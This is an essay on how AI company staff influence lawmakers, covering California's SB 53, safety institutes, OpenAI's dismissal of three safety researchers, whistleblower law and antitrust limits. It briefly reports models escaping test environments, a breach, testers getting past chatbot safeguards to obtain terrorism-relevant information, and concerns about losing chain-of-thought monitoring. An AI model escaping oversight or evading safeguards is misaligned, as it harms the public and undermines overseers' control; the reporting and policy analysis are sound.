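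Newsom then asked a group of academics for a report on frontier AI. The report came out in June 2025 and recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote many of these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | Take reasonable care, and test for severe harm | Publish a plan for assessing and managing the risk |
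| Shutting down a model | Must be able to | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

The 2024 signers lost most of what they had asked for. Their letter stressed testing and safeguards, while SB 53 mainly requires large companies to truthfully describe their own. But SB 53 kept many of the 2024 bill's subjects, and the Illinois law of 2026 brought back the yearly audit. The letter probably helped keep the idea of such a law respectable after the veto, though Wiener was going to try again anyway. The academics' report also gave Newsom a much easier way to change his mind than the letter, which he had already rejected.

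### Work inside government

Paul Christiano helped develop the method companies use to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He worked at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit that studied how to test models for dangerous abilities. In April 2024 the US commerce secretary appointed him head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run such tests for the government.

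By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. In November, seven months after Christiano's appointment, the institute published its first joint test with its British counterpart, so officials could read a government's own findings about a frontier model. The two institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, examining its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how easily users could get round its safeguards.

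They still could not require anything, because the agreements were voluntary. After Donald Trump returned to office, he revoked the order behind much of the previous administration's AI policy, and in June 2025 his commerce secretary removed "safety" from the institute's name. The testing continued under Trump, but with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Researchers who work for the government accept that elected politicians can redirect their work.

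Britain has relied more heavily on people from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer and, in 2025, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute began with about £100 million and offered researchers early access to several companies' unreleased models, which they could not get at a university.

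#### Why a test can matter more than a letter

Insiders can use letters to ask officials to act on dangerous models, and tests help determine which models count as dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government will delay any model that can complete at least 25 of 50 hacking tasks, and that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of completing each task on any one try. If the tester allows one try per task, the model will complete about 5 tasks and easily avoid the delay. If the tester allows ten independent tries per task, the model's chance of completing each task at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so it will complete about 33 tasks and the government will delay it.

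An engineer who chooses how many tries a test allows can change the result without any change to the law or the model. The choice may be reasonable, perhaps because real attackers try more than once, but a minister may never hear of it. People who have built models know which of these choices matter, so a few of them in a testing institute may affect more decisions than a petition with a thousand signatures.

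This power could soon grow in the United States. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. An agency with too few skilled testers to finish in time would therefore lose its say over the release.

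Drafting a law requires the same knowledge. Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the law might not have applied to it. An engineer in the right congressional office could have noticed this problem quickly.

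Fellowships are one way for technical experts to work inside government. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with AI and biotechnology expertise in Congress and federal agencies, though critics object to some of Horizon's funding sources. A fellow typically spends a year or so writing briefings, preparing questions for hearings and commenting on drafts. Fellows' influence is hard to measure because members of Congress take credit for the work, which is partly why offices are willing to have fellows.

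The European Union let independent experts lead the drafting of a document with more legal weight. Its AI Act says in general terms what developers of the most capable models must do about serious risks, and leaves the details to a code of practice. About a thousand participants, including the companies, commented on the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in the field, chaired the group on reducing risks. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they are complying with the Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The drafters had to negotiate each version with companies and governments, so the code is milder than many of them would have written alone, but it still gives European officials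 specific commitments to check.

### Expert reports

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first full edition came out in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts, and the second in February 2026. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated members of its advisory panel. The report reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, and deliberately recommends no policies.

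This restraint lets a minister cite the report and claim to be only describing the evidence, whereas citing an open letter means taking a side. The report also sets out where experts disagree, so a government that wants to do nothing can quote it too. It is likely to have the most influence in countries without their own testing institute, where officials would otherwise depend on what the companies publish.

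In September 2026, scientists at AI companies also put their names to a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and therefore their own improvement. Their signatures matter because most of the evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is inside the companies, so outside academics writing the same paper would have had to guess at more of it.

Scientists have also met across borders, as physicists did during the Cold War. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Governments have not turned the red lines into a treaty, but the meetings help scientists on each side tell their own officials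 what the other side fears. In China, where researchers are unlikely to petition their government in public, this may be one of the few ways they can influence it.

An expert report has the best chance of being acted on when someone with power has asked for it. Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, to test four popular chatbots. All four at first refused dangerous requests, but within 12 hours the testers had obtained information from each that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT. Hassan is planning hearings in the new Congress. The Franck Report, which physicists wrote in 1945, had no such official waiting for its findings.

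### Staff donations

Insiders can also try to influence who becomes a lawmaker by donating to campaigns. American campaign committees must report to the Federal Election Commission the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200 in total, so staff donations above that total are on the public record, unlike private briefings.

In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. If all 1,134 first-day signers of "Pacing the Frontier" had given one candidate the maximum, they would have raised about $7.9 million, almost exactly what Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores. But they would have had to agree on a candidate, and not all of them could have donated, because the law forbids donations by foreigners who are not permanent residents and many AI researchers come from abroad.

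Super PACs have no such limits, which favours the very rich. The seven OpenAI employees who funded Guardrails Alliance gave about $31,000 each, while Greg Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future more than a hundred times as much as all seven together. There is no good evidence that the seven employees' money decided a race. But it did put a disagreement inside OpenAI into a public record, where reporters found it, two months before Brockman dropped his second donation. The embarrassment may have had more effect than any advertising the seven could have bought.

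### The new Congress

The November elections gave the Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. From January 2027, they will control the committees in both chambers and can call hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Some members already treat staff warnings as a reason to act. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari asking how many more of the AI companies' engineers and scientists would need to speak up before Congress regulated the industry.

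On 19 November three House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of legislators with a shared interest. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) describes it as the first in Congress to focus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. The founders cited the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as their reason for starting it, and did not cite any letter or resignation.

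The caucus can't pass legislation itself, but it plans to bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers when an AI system malfunctions or someone breaks into it. If Haas was right about when officials listen to experts, these briefings could matter a good deal. However, the developers' seats may go to company lobbyists instead of staff, because lobbyists respond faster and have permission to talk.

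Congress has not settled which committee will handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select committee, a temporary panel on a single subject. They also report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. A single panel could hire technical staff and build up knowledge. Without one, insiders may have to explain the same facts to half a dozen committees, though they would also have more chances of finding a sympathetic chair.

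Passing a law will be harder than holding a hearing. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, so he would quite possibly veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans if every member voted. The new caucus has seven Republicans, all in the House.

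## How can employers and governments limit this influence?

Employers can dismiss insiders who warn lawmakers about AI, or use staff contracts to take away their shares. Governments decide how far employers may use these powers, and sometimes retaliate themselves, as the Pentagon did against Anthropic.

### Contracts and shares

AI companies generally make staff sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal private information about the business. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based only on public facts. A former engineer who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can tell a newspaper that her old employer is reckless, as long as she doesn't explain how its models work. She can't safely make that criticism if she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement.

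Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

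That may well be true, but a company can silence people with a threat it never carries out. An employee who holds $2 million in shares and sees a one-in-ten chance of losing them by speaking out faces an expected loss of $200,000.

The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported that OpenAI then said it would release former staff from the agreements. Anthropic conceded that July that some of its own past agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. No court had ordered either company to act. One contributor to *OpenAI exodus*, an online discussion of that spring's departures, expected investors to keep buying OpenAI's shares but doubted that people would want to work for a company known to have used such agreements.

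### The "Right to Warn"

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints, asked AI companies for four commitments:

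1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to withhold vested money from critics
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also take concerns to the public if they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

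OpenAI largely met the request about non-disparagement. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed the letter, credited the company for this but wrote on X that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

OpenAI only partly met the request for an anonymous process. It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), but the signers had also wanted a way to reach regulators and outside experts. That summer, a group of senators asked whether OpenAI itself followed the whistleblower protections it required of its suppliers (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*).

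No frontier company appears to have accepted the last request, which would let an employee publish the company's secrets after deciding for herself that the other processes had failed. OpenAI says that it has a culture of open criticism, but three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 say that this culture is disappearing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang spent their last months at OpenAI pressing for more cooperation on safety across the industry. Korbak and Balesni were especially worried about losing the ability to follow how models reason. Many advanced models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Some newer designs do more of this work inside the network, where nobody can read it. These designs may perform better, so a company that avoids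 them while its competitors don't could fall behind.

By August, Balesni and others had drafted a proposal for companies to renounce such designs together, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

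On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI started looking for a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers and others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

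The three safety researchers OpenAI fired say it gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) and other outlets quoted posts and interviews in which each researcher described the conversation differently.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
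| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had taken out sensitive details and never leaked secrets |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI's research leaders said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to contact with METR. A spokeswoman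 later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

In their open letter of 8 October, the researchers denied being the source for The Information's article. Dent reported that they also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not to use the dismissals as a "pretext" for breaking it. OpenAI replied that it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

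Balesni first said that OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety above its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). By late October he was less sure, and in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* he says part of him hopes it was only a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

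The evidence about colleagues' reactions is mostly second-hand. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but frightened colleagues are unlikely to tell a newspaper themselves.

Campaigners and the twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman described the three researchers as whistleblowers. A campaigner in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) accused Altman of dismissing "the very people hired to keep us safe". The whistleblower label doesn't fit well with the researchers' own defence that they disclosed nothing confidential and stayed within their jobs.

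The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Constantin reported that they wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, but no public reply from OpenAI is known. Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the employees' internal warning achieved nothing, which is the situation the last request in "Right to Warn" was meant for.

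#### What is not publicly known

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential. It is also unknown whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken people for the same conduct.

Even an honest leak investigation can catch mainly safety researchers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 employees know a secret design, that 20 of them regularly talk to outside safety groups, and that 30 per cent of those 20 and 30 per cent of the other 180 use messaging apps the company hasn't approved. Investigators who start with the 20 will find about six rule-breakers, all in contact with safety groups, and miss about 54 others. To tell retaliation from an honest investigation, one would need to know how OpenAI treated other people who had used Signal.

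Two earlier dismissals make outsiders more suspicious. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo on weak security, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. OpenAI may have been right both times, but outsiders could not check its reasons.

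### What the law protects

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Foreign staff have more to lose, because an engineer on the usual skilled-worker visa has about 60 days after being dismissed to find another employer or leave the country. Whistleblower laws limit employers' power to dismiss staff, but most cover only reports of lawbreaking.

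In a made-up case, an engineer in San Francisco writes software for training models and has no safety duties. She discovers that her company's monitors don't detect when AI agents leave their test environment. She fears break-ins that could cost other businesses $200 million, but knows of no law that requires better monitors. Her manager does nothing, so she tells the state attorney general, and the company fires her.

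| Rule | Whom it protects | What they must be reporting | Does it help her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A suspected breach of the law | Not unless she can point to one |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | A breach of SB 53, or a danger of catastrophe | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and job applicants | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Perhaps, if she worked in Europe |
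| National Labor Relations Act | Employees acting together, except supervisors | Nothing, but the action must concern their interests as employees | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former staff and contractors of AI companies | A specific danger, a security weakness or a breach of federal law | Yes, if it becomes law |

SB 53 excludes her because her job does not involve safety risks and because the law's definition of catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

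SB 53 would give much stronger protection to a member of the safety team who reasonably feared a catastrophe. It would cover her reports to managers, the attorney general or a federal authority. If she showed that a report had contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the law does not protect disclosures to journalists or private groups such as METR, so the OpenAI researchers could rely on it, if at all, only for concerns they raised inside the company.

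The claim that a danger breaks no law can also be disputed. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claimed that by testing models without adequate safeguards, the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. If the courts accept that argument, people like the engineer could say they were reporting a breach of the law, and the general whistleblower law would cover them.

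She would have a stronger claim in Europe, because a company that ignores a serious danger there may be breaking the AI Act. Since August 2026, the whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches to an authority and, in some cases, people who go public, for instance because the danger is imminent. But the directive works through national laws, so it would probably not help an employee in California.

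American labour law protects joint action by employees, whether or not they belong to a union. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that this can include appeals to legislators, but the action must concern the employees' own interests at work. A joint protest against colleagues' dismissals would qualify more easily than a letter about human extinction. Employees can also lose their protection by attacking the employer's product. In 1953 the Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute.

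The labour act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others for the employer. Many senior researchers run teams, so the act probably excludes many of the people whose signatures impress officials most.

#### The pending federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The phrase comes from the whistleblower law for federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers' claims into private arbitration. It would give people six years to file a claim but would not pay them for reporting, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal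 AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, a shortcut that any senator can block, and it was still pending in November. Its best chance was as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed in June. Congress had not released the defence bill's final text by 4 December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that leaders had agreed to include limits on chip exports but did not mention whistleblowers, so the amendment's fate was unclear. If neither version passes before the new Congress convenes on 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), supporters will have to reintroduce it.

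### Competition law

Antitrust law is another obstacle for staff who want all companies to slow down together. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Subscribers could argue that a joint slowdown harms them much as price-fixing would, because they get a worse product for the same money. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

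They first have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Amodei had called for a slower pace earlier that month, and Altman and Musk had publicly agreed with him. But companies may lawfully hold the same opinion, or make the same decision, as long as each decides for itself.

If there was an agreement, good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that it was not for the engineers to decide whether competition is good or bad. The industry-wide promise that Balesni proposed, to avoid designs nobody can monitor, could raise the same problem.

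A demand from staff is legally different from an agreement between firms. Courts generally protect people who jointly petition the government, even for rules that would restrict competition, so "Pacing the Frontier" carried little legal risk for its signers. Employees can also urge their own managers to slow down, because competition law normally treats a company and its staff as one party.

"We Will Not Be Divided" came closer to legal trouble because it asked two competitors, Google and OpenAI, to refuse the same terms from the same customer. The request was lawful, but if managers at the two companies had then agreed with each other to refuse, a court might have called it a boycott. Employees who carry assurances between managers at rival companies, such as a promise that one company will stop if the other does, could help prove such an agreement.

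Jointly refusing to work is legally riskier than signing a letter. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped taking cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more. The lawyers had argued that better pay would improve the defence of the poor. They were independent businesses, whereas an exemption from antitrust law protects ordinary strikes by employees. It is unclear whether that exemption would cover a strike over the pace of AI development.

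Competition law therefore restricts what employers can grant more than what staff can request. It also gives reluctant managers a respectable reason to refuse, and it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage staff from discussing a slowdown with friends at rival firms.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or impose the same limits on every company so that they don't need an agreement. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already allows the government to approve and supervise some agreements between companies, and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims.

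### Secrecy and independent reporting

Employers have good reasons to keep some information secret. In autumn 2026, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meetings, The Free Press Journal reported. In November, OpenAI accused Apple of getting OpenAI's hardware plans from an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple denies using him to get the plans.

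Secrecy can also serve safety. If a new design makes models both stronger and harder to monitor, a leak helps competitors copy it. After the article on Astra appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly expressed worry about starting a race to adopt such designs. Leaks can also damage internal debate, because people who expect to read their messages in the press may stop putting their doubts in writing.

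Searching for leaks has drawbacks too. In its dispute with Apple, OpenAI itself objected that Apple had monitored a former employee's personal messages without permission. His case differs from that of the three researchers, who still worked at OpenAI when it asked them to unlock their phones. But employees who think security staff may read their private chats will hesitate to contact an auditor. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff can deal with auditors, which would help both honest employees and leak investigators.

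An independent reporting channel lets an employee show secret information to someone who can assess it but will not publish it. An employee of an American intelligence agency can take a classified complaint to an inspector general, a watchdog inside the government, and from there to the intelligence committees of Congress. This keeps the information secret and makes it harder for managers to bury the complaint.

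SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an internal process for reporting concerns anonymously and to give the person who made the report monthly updates. But anonymity offers little protection if only five people know about the design in question, and an internal process leaves the company to judge its own conduct.

Outside auditors are more independent. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees they should share information with METR, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and Redwood, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

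Anthropic's exception is reasonable as a security measure, but architectures were what worried Korbak and Balesni at OpenAI, and an Anthropic employee with the same worry could not give METR the details. She would need to report to a body that the company trusts with the design and that has engineers who can understand it. Under SB 53 she could go to the attorney general or a federal authority, but a prosecutor's office is unlikely to have such engineers, and CAISI, the obvious federal candidate, is small and poorly funded.

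## Is this influence legitimate, and who holds these people to account?

Whether employers and governments should limit what AI staff do depends partly on whether the staff's influence is legitimate. A government decision is legitimate when the way officials reached it gives the people it binds good reason to accept it. The engineers who sign letters and brief senators are unelected, but so are lobbyists and newspaper editors, and few people object when those groups tell a government what they think. AI staff are a harder case because officials often cannot check what they say and may depend on their work.

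### Informing, refusing and blocking

An engineer who tells a senator that her company's monitors do not work needs no mandate from voters, because the senator still makes the decision. She should be truthful, admit what she does not know, and have a good reason for breaking any promise of secrecy.

Refusing work requires even less justification, because nobody has a right to a particular person's labour. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in autumn 2026 because his team was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Google could carry on without him.

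Making it impossible for an elected government to carry out a lawful decision needs a much stronger justification than refusing to take part, because people who disagree must live with the result and cannot vote the blockers out. Refusals can add up to a block even if nobody intends one. Suppose parliament orders a monitoring system that 40 engineers in the country could build, and the job takes ten of them. If 30 refuse, the work can still go ahead. A thirty-first refusal stops it by leaving only nine, even though that engineer did the same as the other 30.

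In a similar case in California in 2006, two anaesthetists refused to take part in an execution and the state had to postpone it. Each had a right to refuse, but together they held up a punishment that the state's voters had approved. Opponents of the death penalty will find this easy to accept because they like the result, which is a reason to question one's own approval when a few people block a government's decision.

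If every company able to supply the Pentagon had refused to do so in early 2026, they would have come close to blocking it. Persuading Congress to reject a bill is different, because elected members still cast the votes. A lawsuit is also different, because a judge who overturns an unlawful order uses powers the constitution gives to courts.

### The case for listening to insiders

The argument for staff influence has three premises: insiders know of dangers that others cannot see, people who know of a grave danger should warn those who can prevent it, and governments make better decisions when they have been warned.

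Insiders know more than anyone else about unreleased models and how their managers behave, but some of their warnings go beyond this knowledge. Someone who has trained models for three years may know little about arms control or labour markets. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, he was making a judgement rather than reporting a measurement. People who already believe that AI will transform the world are also more likely to take a job at an AI company. A defender can reply that officials have economists and diplomats to consult on other subjects, while only insiders can tell them whether a company's monitoring works. This is convincing for facts about models and companies, but officials have less reason to defer to insiders' forecasts, though these still deserve a hearing.

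The duty to warn is hard to deny in general, but false alarms do damage too. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argued that Jacob Coxon's resignation had set off a "mass panic" in which nobody could make sensible policy. Whether a warning is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the danger is. Suppose a warning would make a government delay a model by a month, at a cost of $1 billion, and the delay would prevent $100 billion of damage if the danger is real. The warning is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. If the delay would prevent the damage only one time in five, the chance has to be above 5 per cent.

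Extinction would be so much worse than a $100 billion loss that, by the same arithmetic, almost any suspicion of it would justify almost any alarm. So the size of the harm can't justify an alarm by itself. People who warn of extinction also need to support their probability estimates with evidence others can examine. They can first raise their concerns with someone in confidence, then go public if that fails, as the "Right to Warn" signers proposed in 2024.

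Whether warnings improve decisions depends on what else officials hear. They have limited time, and a vivid danger can distract them from a less dramatic one that is already hurting people. They may also use a warning for their own purposes, as the Pentagon's supporters did when they cited Anthropic's warning. But a government that hears nothing from engineers relies on company lobbyists instead, so its decisions aren't neutral either. It is better for officials to call more witnesses than to exclude engineers.

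Wiblin thinks staff and the public must be able to press companies directly, because events are moving so fast that there will often be no time for legislation. This argument doesn't rely on governments deciding well. He may be right about the speed, but leaders who want to bypass a parliament usually claim urgency, so urgency should not excuse much. Staff can fairly press a company to be more careful than the law requires, but they would need a far better argument for pressing it to break a law.

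These premises give good support to informing a government but little to blocking one, because knowing about a risk does not give someone the right to decide how much of it others should bear.

### Whom do they speak for?

Critics object that nobody elected these people, that they selected themselves, and that they may want something different from what the public wants.

Anyone may send a petition, so it is a weak objection that the staff who send one are unelected. The managers who currently decide how fast AI develops are unelected too. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, point out that voters can remove a government, and ask why the pace should depend on firms that gain from moving first. When staff press their managers, neither side is elected, but staff who try to override an elected legislature don't have that defence.

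A letter shows only the views of the people who chose to sign it. About a tenth of Anthropic's employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and a senator cannot tell whether the others disagreed, were afraid to sign or never got round to it.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* provides the best evidence on whether experts and the public want the same things. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024.

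| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |

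A legislature that took its views from Pew's experts would be far more optimistic about AI than its voters. But Pew surveyed people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, and did not weight their answers to represent the whole field. Their answers are a poor guide to the views of people who sign letters, who are probably more worried than the average expert. Even within the survey, 60 per cent of university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in private business.

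The signers may be closer to the public's view on the pace of AI development than most experts are. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites Pew figures showing that, by June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. An autumn poll cited by thezvi found that nearly eight in ten respondents wanted to slow or stop AI development.

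The public and AI experts still have different priorities. The pollster David Shor found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after Coxon's resignation had made it much more prominent. In the 2024 survey, 56 per cent of the public were extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with 25 per cent of experts. A voter who wants to protect her job and an engineer who fears extinction may both say that AI should slow down, but they need different policies. A freeze on training new models could satisfy the engineer while companies kept replacing workers with existing models.

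Agreeing with most voters doesn't make the signers their representatives either. If public opinion changed, voters would have no way to replace them.

### Conflicts of interest

Many of these people own shares in AI companies, and their shares could gain or lose from the policies they recommend.

Large AI companies could gain from regulation if it burdens smaller competitors more. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, explains how with an old story about American alcohol laws. Baptists supported a ban on Sunday sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported it because it brought them customers. In the institute's account, sincere advocates teach lawmakers which dangers to worry about, and industry lobbyists then shape the resulting rules. Safety researchers may therefore help their employers profit even if they have no interest in profits themselves.

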